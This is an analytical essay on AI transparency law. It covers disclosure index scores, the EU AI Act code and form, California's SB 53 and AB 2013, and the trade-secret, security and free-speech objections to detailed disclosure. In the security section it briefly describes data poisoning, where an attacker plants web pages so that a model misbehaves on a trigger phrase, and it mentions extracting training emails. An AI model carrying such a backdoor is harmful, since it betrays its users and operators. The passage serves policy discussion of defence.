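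The sample answers that accompany the indicators were also new in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that companies' answers became more standardised, and almost all of IBM's followed the format of the samples. This is encouraging for regulators because sample answers take little effort to write. But the samples were not enough by themselves. After seeing their initial scores, companies corrected, clarified or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, so a regulator would also need staff to handle that correspondence.

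### What companies turned out to be able to disclose

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The Index team, from public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies; the Index team for the other six |

In 2023, the highest scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index were only 47 to 54 out of 100, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Stanford HAI, which houses the project. Seven months later, the mean score on the same 100 indicators had risen by 21 points. The main difference was that the index team had asked companies to report on each indicator. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that developers disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

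Some of these answers were simple, such as that the company used no human labour to create its data. Others were substantial, and several companies disclosed their training compute for the first time. Apparently, nobody had asked precisely for much of the information that companies seemed to be keeping secret. However, these companies had all agreed to take part, and less willing ones might have disclosed less.

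In 2025 IBM scored a record 95, including all 34 points for upstream indicators. It was the only company to disclose information on six of the indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was also the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give an outside body, such as an auditor, access to it. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, with 14 each. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points.

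Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread in scores that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. One company answered 95 of the questions and still sells its models, which at least rules out the strongest claim against standard indicators, that companies cannot answer questions this detailed.

No company earned the point for train-test overlap, although twelve published test scores. Overlap figures would help readers decide how far to believe those scores. To measure overlap, a developer can search its training data for strings of words that also appear in the test questions, then report the share of questions affected for each test. IBM reported to the Index that it had not done this for Granite 3 and would do so for Granite 4. High scores attract customers, and reporting a high overlap would make those scores look worse. Companies therefore have little reason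 to start reporting it on their own, which makes the case for a legal requirement seem especially strong.

### Why the average fell

Much of the drop in the average score from 58 to 40.69 comes from changes in the Index rather than a decline in transparency. The team made several questions stricter and scored a different group of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five that left had averaged a little over 60 the year before.

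The mean score of the nine companies in both editions fell much less, from about 55 to about 49. That calculation uses scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta. Wan and colleagues also give 43 and 28 in places, but only the higher scores produce their published mean.

Even among these nine, the way the team collected information changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's. Companies that write their own reports can disclose information that the team couldn't find by searching, and in 2025 the reports the team prepared scored about half as much as the companies' own. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

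Some of the fall in scores came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024, but did not name a provider in 2025. Both companies had released new models in the meantime, but they had answered these questions before, and naming a provider requires no measurement. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because its flagship model was open-weight in 2024 and closed in 2025.

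The scores show that companies can stop giving answers they gave voluntarily. Meta lost 29 points in 2025, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16, and nothing required any of them to keep answering. Together, the scores are not enough to measure how much less transparent the industry became that year.

Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the official template for the EU's mandatory training-data summaries, and expected a 2026 edition to show the summaries' effect. In early December 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has some newer evidence on training data. Its August analysis of 16 notable open releases found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

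### Is IBM a fair test?

IBM's example is limited evidence that other companies could disclose as much, because its business customers have to answer for the software they buy. IBM Research says transparency has been one of Granite's selling points "from the beginning". The next two companies in the ranking, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. The Index put four companies in this group, and they averaged about five times as many upstream points as the rest. Selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness, though, since the fourth company, Amazon, scored 39.

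IBM's model is also small. The company told Stanford CRFM that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost an estimated $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, the only other company to disclose its costs, gave a total of $7 million to $8 million. IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose their training compute. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, judging by estimates from the research group Epoch AI, disclosed the least about it. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points.

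Size doesn't make compute much harder to report, however. Google told the Index that it endorses an industry method for measuring training compute but will not publish the result, which it regards as a trade secret. The obstacle is Google's unwillingness to disclose the figure, which a legal duty could overcome if lawmakers decide that the information is worth the commercial cost.

IBM's score is weaker evidence on training data. Five of its 12 points for data acquisition came from saying that it used no data from its customers and acquired no new data from human workers. Those disclosures are valid but easy to make, so the score is little evidence of how hard disclosure is for companies that do use such data. A company that trains on conversations with its chatbot would have to list the five products that supplied the most data and explain how it notified their users. One that hires people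 to write or rate answers would have to report their pay, the main countries they work in and their protections.

### Every indicator counts for one point

A developer earns one point each for an organisation chart, for publishing a change log, which all 13 companies did, and for measuring train-test overlap, which none did. Equal weights keep the Index simple and spare the team from arguing over which facts matter most, but they make the total a poor guide to what a reader will learn. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but they differed on 18 indicators, ten of which only Google satisfied and eight only Amazon.

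Scoring each indicator as all or nothing causes a similar problem. Meta disclosed that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The hardware indicator requires the number of chips, so this disclosure did not meet it, even though the hours are more useful for estimating compute.

Lawmakers therefore shouldn't copy all 100 indicators into a statute. They would have to choose the ones that serve a purpose they care about. They would also need to decide whether a partial answer counts as compliance, which matters more when the penalty is a fine than when it is a lost point.

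### Points for answering

The Index scores disclosure, so a company can earn points without behaving well. A developer can earn the point for risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which it would delay a release) by stating that it has none. IBM earned the point for disclosing how well its safeguards work by explaining why it had not measured their effect.

A point also doesn't mean that the answer is true. IBM said that it acquired no new human-generated data, and the Index team relied on IBM's word. IBM also listed Scale, a company known for data labelling, among the firms that license data to it. Both statements can be correct if Scale sold IBM a dataset that already existed.

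Precise answers give outsiders something to check. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as the model IBM's report covers, but IBM's compute, energy and risk figures are for Granite 3.0, and its running speed figures are for Granite 3.1. A buyer of Granite 3.3 would have to ask how much had changed between versions.

IBM's figures for Granite 3.0 8B also seem inconsistent. The company said it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running all 768 chips for 120 days would have taken about 2.2 million chip-hours, and 832,102 is only about 45 days' work for them. Long pauses between stages of training, or other projects sharing the chips, might innocently explain the gap. IBM received full marks for both the hardware and the duration.

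## The case for broad duties with the detail filled in later

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rewrote most of its questions for 2025 after a review by its advisory board and other AI researchers. A legislature that had copied the 2023 questions into a statute would have had to amend it to make the same changes. To avoid this, defenders of broad duties want the statute to name the subject and leave the details to someone who can revise them more quickly.

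Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues for broad duties with the detail filled in later. It proposes a law that would make the largest developers publish a safety framework and, for each model, a system card (a report on how the developer tested the model and what it found). The proposal "deliberately avoids being heavily prescriptive", on the grounds that evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Anthropic would have to obey such a law and already published both documents, so it had an interest in keeping the law loose. But its point about evaluation methods is sound. If a 2023 law had required every developer to report its score on the MMLU benchmark, regulators would now be receiving nearly identical numbers for the leading models.

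This argument is much weaker for physical quantities. A megawatt-hour means the same thing every year, so a better benchmark doesn't make a rule about energy use out of date.

Even a stable unit can end up measuring the wrong thing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The smaller version of o1, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and maths. Training compute had been a reasonable proxy for ability until developers found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answered.

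Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can keep up, since many are "generalists without much expertise in AI development". Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, put his view into a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The draft would have Congress declare that prescriptive regulation of how companies develop a technology is inappropriate while it is "still nascent".

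After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), is often read as support for flexible rules, and it warns that the thresholds in AI laws must be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". It also calls on policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, and it praises California's building codes, which limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches. It notes that "homes get built every day" despite such "extremely prescriptive" standards. The codes became this detailed through a lot of trial and error, and officials keep revising them. This example supports adding detail later rather than leaving it out.

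### Which developers and models a law covers

A disclosure law has to say whom it binds, and drafters have argued about this more than about almost anything else. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold:

| What triggers the duty | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's size or spending | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, in the sample text by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Can miss a small company with an influential model |
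| The cost of making the model | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute for systemic risk in the EU; 10²⁶ in California | Needs frequent updating and ignores the computing power a model uses to answer |
| The model's abilities | A score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Nobody knows the result until after training |
| The model's impact | 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is the Digital Services Act's line for large online platforms | Nobody knows the figure until after release, and developers of open-weight models may never know it |

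The third kind looks the most sensible because many of these laws are about dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities. If finding one brings a company under the law, the easiest way to stay outside it is to run fewer tests.

They prefer to regulate companies based on spending, which changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for non-specialists to follow. Bommasani and colleagues call generic company thresholds "generally undesirable" and point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became hugely influential. The two views are closer than they sound, because Bommasani and colleagues mainly object to measures such as headcount, which can make Anthropic and OpenAI look small and a bank that is trying out AI look enormous. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids that problem, but it could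 still miss a small company whose models become as influential as DeepSeek's.

Whether a rule covers a model can depend on the threshold regulators choose. The AI Act's own test, "significant generality", gives developers almost nothing to calculate. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, trained with 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP, meets that test and counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, although it is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold for frontier models.

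Someone other than the company also needs to check whether it meets a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let each company decide whether it was covered. The result was "widespread null compliance", meaning that most companies concluded they had nothing to report.

Compute thresholds raise their own disputes about what to count, such as failed training runs, and about which models are covered. Suppose Alder uses a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then trains a new model with so little compute that it falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should count as covered because a covered model helped to design it, and what should happen if human researchers did half the work. They think such questions can be answered, but in too many ways. Two states could adopt the same threshold, answer these questions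 differently, and end up regulating different models.

### Catastrophes, modifications and summaries

The numbers in definitions of catastrophic risk make them look more precise than they are. Ball's draft keeps SB 53's figure of $1 billion in damage but raises the number of people killed or seriously injured from 50 to 100. Both texts apply these figures to a "foreseeable and material risk", but neither specifies how likely an event must be to count as material.

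Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a model will help someone to cause such a disaster in a given year. If a statute set a cut-off at one in 1,000, it would mostly sort companies by how confident their staff felt. For example, Alder's staff might put their model's risk at one in 10,000 and Birch's staff might put theirs at one in 100, which would place the two companies on opposite sides of the cut-off. For now, the word "material" is probably better than a number, provided that developers have to explain how they applied it.

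The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader. The Act's definition, which Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise, includes negative effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A developer could spend years looking for every risk to society as a whole, so someone has to supply a shorter list to make this duty usable.

Drafters also have to decide when a changed model needs a new report. Developers update their models constantly, and a new report for every update would give readers too much to read. SB 53 requires one when a model is "substantially modified". The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a numerical threshold for a related question. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This threshold is easy to calculate, but a little extra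 training can remove a model's safeguards while using far less compute than that.

In a longer proposal, Anthropic (2026) instead suggests a new system card when a model is "materially more capable" than anything the developer has released before, or when the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. That would cover the stripped model, but it would lead to arguments about what "materially" means.

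The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A novelist could take this to mean that the summary must show which collections might contain her book, while a developer could take it to mean that naming only a few large datasets is enough. The Act left the choice between these readings to an official template.

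### How vague words help opponents agree

In October 2024, weeks after the veto of SB 1047, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, jointly published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They still disagreed about the bill but agreed on four measures, including that developers should publish their "safety cases". A safety case would not need a regulator's approval, but it would have to explain how a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe.

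Both men could want this for different reasons. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous can hope that publishing a safety case will expose weak reasoning, while someone who distrusts regulators can be reassured that they have no power to reject it. If the two had tried to specify the evidence, such as how many biologists must try to misuse the model and for how long, they would have had to agree on how dangerous the models were. They also avoided defining a dangerous capability by having developers announce each "novel and major capability", as measured by the developers' own safety plans.

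SB 53 relied on similar wording. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends the law for leaving companies room to experiment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules, could support the same text, calling it "a good first step for transparency" (ARI, 2025).

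They could agree only because the text left the main question open. When federal policymakers began to consider a national law, ARI called SB 53 "woefully inadequate" for that purpose. According to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill despite its vague wording, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

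### The EU's route from statute to form

The EU has gone furthest in adding detail after passing a law. The AI Act lists what developers must document and lets the Commission amend the lists as technology changes. Article 56 calls for codes of practice, which show developers how to comply. For the first code, the AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and invited comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code in July 2025.

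The Act tells the AI Office to aim for codes that contain "key performance indicators as appropriate", but the finished Transparency chapter has none. Under its three measures, as Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise them, developers draw up the documentation and keep it current, provide it to those entitled to it, and protect it from errors and unwanted changes. Business customers get their part within 14 days of asking. The measures do not define what counts as a good answer about, for example, training compute.

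That detail is in the Model Documentation Form attached to the chapter. Many of its fields call for a description, but several ask for numbers, and the precision depends on who is asking:

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
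| Training compute, in FLOP | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Energy used in training, in megawatt-hours | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |

If Alder trained a model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Office could learn that figure, a national authority could learn only that it was around 10²⁵, and a bank using the model would learn neither. This arrangement would be awkward to write into a statute, and a legislature would probably have had to negotiate every cell of the table. The Commission can change "one" to "two" in a form without amending the Act.

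The form specifies units, precision and recipients more exactly than it specifies method. Until the Commission prescribes methods for compute and energy, developers describe whatever method they used. An official can see that Alder and Birch counted differently, but can't easily convert one figure into the other.

For the most powerful models, the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets firm deadlines but leaves the choice of tests open. As Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it, a developer reviews its safety framework at least every 12 months and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The developer must estimate the probability and severity of each harm and use "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The developer largely decides what counts as state of the art, at least until someone challenges the choice. Anthropic urged the same caution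 on American lawmakers, and it seems justified here because a named test might be outdated before the next annual review.

Developers can also decline to sign the Code, so its requirements, which are more exact than the Act's, bind only the companies that choose them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Both must still give regulators the information listed in the Act, but they haven't promised to use the form's units or level of precision.

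### Who can fill in the American laws

SB 53 has a narrower update process. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating. The department can only recommend changes, and the Reason Foundation doubts that the legislature will act on them. All three definitions also concern who must report, so updating them won't require developers to state how many times their testers tried to misuse a model.

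The reports could still become more exact without an amendment. Large developers must disclose how they incorporate national and international standards into their work, as Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) explains. If a standards body publishes a good method for testing whether models help with biological weapons, a company that ignores it will be expected to explain why. This depends on the standards bodies finishing their standards and on someone reading the companies' explanations.

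New York's RAISE Act goes further by giving a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, so the state can add to what developers report without new legislation. How much the office will ask for is still unknown.

Even Ball, who opposes prescriptive rules, would leave some of this work to a regulator. His draft lets the Federal Trade Commission prescribe how companies count monthly active users and further define "substantial modification". The draft already contains much of the counting rule, including the item, unit, boundary and period. A user is a distinct person in the United States who, in a calendar month, starts at least one authenticated session or makes one call to the model through its programming interface. Developers whose products minors might use are covered if they average 25 million such users over 12 months.

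The same draft asks developers to describe their safety tests in general terms. People who dislike detailed rules seem to accept detail about who a law covers, because companies need to know that before they can plan, but to resist detail about what those companies must disclose. Some of that resistance is a fair judgement about immature tests. But Ball defined a user count even though methods for counting users aren't mature either.

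Anthropic has also moved towards giving regulators a larger role. By June 2026 it considered transparency alone "not sufficient". It now wants a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and it accepts that the agency might make rules to keep its guidance current, with safeguards against excessive discretion. It also proposes a way to judge a report without prescribing what it must contain. A reader of the public version should be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion" about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the developer knows. An outside evaluator with that access would publish a review of whether the report was adequate.

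This is an attractive way to deal with tests that go out of date, because the standard stays the same when the tests change. But it would not make Alder's report comparable with Birch's, and it depends heavily on the evaluator. Anthropic itself admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet.

### When the detail is late or never comes

Critics of broad duties reply that the detail may never be filled in. ARI faults SB 53 for lacking "flexibility to evolve". The complaint is correct, because loose wording lets companies adapt but doesn't let the state demand more as it learns more, unless the statute also gives someone that power. Imprecise texts are also easy to copy. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the 2026 federal draft closely tracked the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Ball's draft would bar states for three years from placing new disclosure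 duties on how developers build, test and release models, so states could not fill the gaps in the meantime.

Companies may also end up writing the detail. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that its proposed framework resembled its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that putting such frameworks into law would stop companies from withdrawing them later. That would be a benefit, but it would do more to keep companies publishing a document than to preserve the detail in it. Wan and colleagues record that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of these in 2025. AI21 would have complied in both years with a law that only required it to publish a report about its model.

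Regulators have good reason to involve the companies, which know the most about their own tests. Bommasani and colleagues think that industry's safety frameworks could help people agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with outside auditors. But this becomes a problem if only the companies can say whether a framework is too weak. ARI (2026) therefore wants the federal government to define an adequate framework and hold every covered developer to that minimum.

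The EU's record gives some support to each side. Parts of the detail are precise, but it arrived late. The Act called for the Code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' duties began. The AI Office could not fine developers for another year after that. There is still no common method for measuring energy, more than a year after the duty to document energy use took effect.

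It is harder to tell whether the Code has improved disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed it scored slightly higher on the 2025 Index than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from downstream matters such as usage policies, while training data and compute remained among the most opaque subjects. Signatories may also have been more open before they signed. The Index counts only public information, and the form goes to regulators and customers, so a company could complete it perfectly without raising its score.

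The EU had one protection against endless delay. If the Code had not been ready by August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself, so companies that disliked the drafts couldn't count on avoiding detailed rules by letting the talks fail. SB 53 has no such fallback for its public reports. If California never settles what a good summary of a risk assessment contains, each developer will keep deciding for itself.

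## The case against detailed disclosure: secrecy, security and legal risk

Google took part in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index but left most of the questions about how it built Gemini 2.5 unanswered. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records the company's responses, many of which give a reason. Google earned eight of the 34 upstream points. Its responses to the other 26 indicators fall into six groups:

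| Google's response | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The details would help attackers | 5 | Public datasets; outside access to the data |
| The figures would expose trade secrets | 2 | Compute for the final run; compute including experiments |
| The figure is confidential business information | 1 | Cost of the model |
| No standard method of measurement exists | 3 | Energy, carbon, water |
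| A refusal without a reason | 6 | Size of the data; mix of languages; length of training |
| An answer too general or incomplete to count | 9 | Data filtering; number of chips |

Companies' refusals to disclose are hardest to defend when they give no reason. Google would not disclose the size of its training data, though Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer all did. Google's complaint about measurement is partly fair, since the EU hasn't settled on a method for measuring energy use either. The arguments about secrecy and security need a longer answer.

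### What competitors could work out

Google's objection to reporting compute is mainly about combinations of figures. It told the Index that a FLOP count, "along with parameters", could give competitors an idea of its approach if it also had to describe its architecture and training data. The arithmetic supports this. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so:

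> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Anyone who knows two of a model's training compute, parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate the third. IBM used 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which implies about 12 trillion tokens. A competitor can then see how IBM divided its compute between model size and length of training, one of the main choices a developer makes.

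Ranges make this calculation much less useful. Suppose Alder's model has 200 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. With both figures, Birch can work out that the model processed about 20 trillion tokens. If Alder rounds its compute to the nearest power of ten, Birch can only tell that the token count is between 2.6 trillion and 26 trillion. However, "about 10²⁵" doesn't show which side of the EU's threshold for systemic risk the model is on. A range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would show that the model is above the threshold and still leave Birch with a tenfold uncertainty. Regulators who allow ranges should therefore start and end them at the legal thresholds.

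xAI, which develops the Grok models, makes the fullest argument for secrecy about data in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against AB 2013. It says the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods are all trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because rivals don't know it and that the owner works to keep secret. In xAI's example, many developers collect legal data from the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, may train a better model. If that developer had to name the source, its rivals could start collecting from it immediately. This argument seems right to me for sources but less convincing for total size, which doesn't reveal what to collect.

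xAI also argues that forcing it to publish these secrets would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. But the Court also held that a company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the government could disclose them. That probably helps California more with new models than with those that developers released before AB 2013 passed in September 2024, which the law also covers.

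The district court did not accept xAI's claim at this stage. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had also posted a limited summary that it says reveals no trade secrets. It mainly fears that California will find that summary inadequate and demand more.

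Aggregation would protect individual sources. A developer could report that 5% of its data is legal text without mentioning Justia. That figure would help a law firm choose a model, but it wouldn't tell a novelist whether her book was used. Too much aggregation makes a figure useless. In response to the Index's question about how much water was used to train Gemini 2.5, Google gave the total for all its data centres and offices in 2023, about 24 billion litres.

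Regulators could also let developers delay disclosure, because secrets about models lose value quickly. xAI released Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. With a one-year delay, Grok-2's details would have come out after both of its successors. The novelist could still use those details, but a business choosing a model would get them too late. Delay also protects a developer less if its new models reuse the old data.

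Some developers already disclose details about training, which is some evidence against the strongest claims about the need for secrecy. DeepSeek, whose models compete with those of much larger companies, reported how long its final training run took, what hardware it used and how it divided compute among its teams. IBM and Writer reported their compute and costs. But DeepSeek and IBM give their model weights away, so they may have less to protect, and nobody outside these companies can tell whether disclosure harmed them, or how much.

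### Details that could help attackers

Google told the Index that detailed reporting on datasets "provides a roadmap for attackers to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data". Suppose Birch reveals that it collects text from a small cooking site every month. An attacker could plant pages there that train Birch's next model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, a technique called data poisoning. If Birch reveals that it trained on customer emails, an attacker has a reason to try extracting them from the model.

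The security risk depends on which details a developer discloses. A list of web addresses with collection dates would help an attacker choose a target, but a total token count would not. Google used almost the same sentence about security to explain why it withheld its public datasets, its sources of user data and the names of any outsiders with access to the data. This explanation is least persuasive for the names, because an auditor's name doesn't reveal what the data contain, though it might give hackers a second company to attack.

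Developers can disclose useful information even about security. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much weakens security little, if at all.

When details really are dangerous to publish, it makes sense to disclose them only to the regulator, and much of the EU's form already works this way. The public then has to trust the regulator to read what it receives. The regulator also becomes an attractive target for attackers, since one break-in could expose confidential information from several developers.

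Redaction with a stated reason at least lets the public see that something is missing. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This approach works only if someone with access to the full version checks the reasons, because developers could otherwise cite security to withhold almost anything.

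### Answers that invite lawsuits

In 2025, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. The case concerned pirated copies of books, so where the company got its data mattered greatly. Answering AB 2013's questions about training data honestly and completely could help copyright holders or users start a lawsuit.

The penalty for a vague answer may be much smaller. AB 2013 sets no penalty, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each day without an adequate summary as one violation, a year would cost Alder at most $912,500. Matching Anthropic's settlement at that rate would take 600,000 violations.

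A court could count differently, perhaps by the number of Californian users, and it could order Alder to publish a better summary. But Alder can't take back an admission, so its lawyers would probably tell it to write "public and licensed sources" and wait for the state to object before adding detail.

Even plaintiffs in court can struggle to get a list of training data they trust. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A summary on a website, which no opposing lawyer examines, is unlikely to be more complete.

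Liability also discourages companies from reporting risks. In the 2025 Index, only four companies published results from pre-release risk tests at release, far fewer than published capability scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits from injured customers more likely.

The liability objection differs from the others because disclosure that harms the developer may benefit someone else. If Alder unlawfully copied a novelist's book, one purpose of disclosure is to help the novelist find out. The objection is fairer when developers that followed the law raise it, because they still have to pay to defend themselves.

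Larger penalties would give developers more reason to disclose. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is up to €300 million. Legislators could instead stop plaintiffs from using the disclosures as evidence, but the novelist would then be less able to act on what she learned about the use of her book. Sending the information only to a regulator would also limit what she could do, unless the regulator acted on her behalf.

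### The burden on small developers

Much of the cost of reporting is fixed. A company with 20 employees has to find records, define terms and pay a lawyer, much as Google does, but it has far fewer people to do the work. The Index gave companies four weeks to answer its 100 questions, and up to two more weeks on request. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It covers free systems and anyone who substantially modifies a model, including by retraining or fine-tuning it. A two-person team that fine-tunes an open model and offers it to Californians would have to publish a summary, but it is unclear how much the team would have to say about the original training data, which it may never have seen. xAI raised a similar question about systems that other companies had built, but the court didn't answer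 it because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems.

The Index gives little support to the idea that small companies can't report in detail. Wan and colleagues found that smaller companies tended to be more willing than the largest ones to disclose how they built their models. But high scorers such as Writer and AI21 Labs are established businesses whose customers want this information, so their scores are weak evidence that two people with a fine-tuned model could report as much.

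Exempting small firms from disclosure would spare them the work, but it could also exempt the developer of an influential model, as DeepSeek's rise showed. A narrower exemption, for people who modify someone else's model, would be better. They could report only the data they added and name the original developer, which would take little effort and show readers where to look for more information.

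### What an American law can make a company say

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. How easily a disclosure law survives depends on which of three tests a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
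|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws survive |

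In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that required social media platforms to report on how they moderated content. The reports had to use categories the state chose, including hate speech, racism and misinformation, so a platform had to decide what counted as hate speech in order to report how much it had removed. The court applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that a state could still require platforms to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

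A rule that asked Alder for a number such as "12 trillion tokens" would be easier to defend than one that asked how biased its data are, because only the second would require Alder to take a position on what counts as bias, which is contested. The dispute can also be scientific. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, though in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from phones.

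This gives legislators a reason to specify exactly which facts developers must report, but to be careful about requiring judgements. A state would take less legal risk by asking Alder how many hours its testers spent trying to misuse a model than by making Alder rate the model's danger on an official scale. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their own safety frameworks, which looks more like publishing an existing policy than giving an official rating, so its vagueness may give it some legal protection.

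xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is testing how far this reasoning extends to AI. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data.

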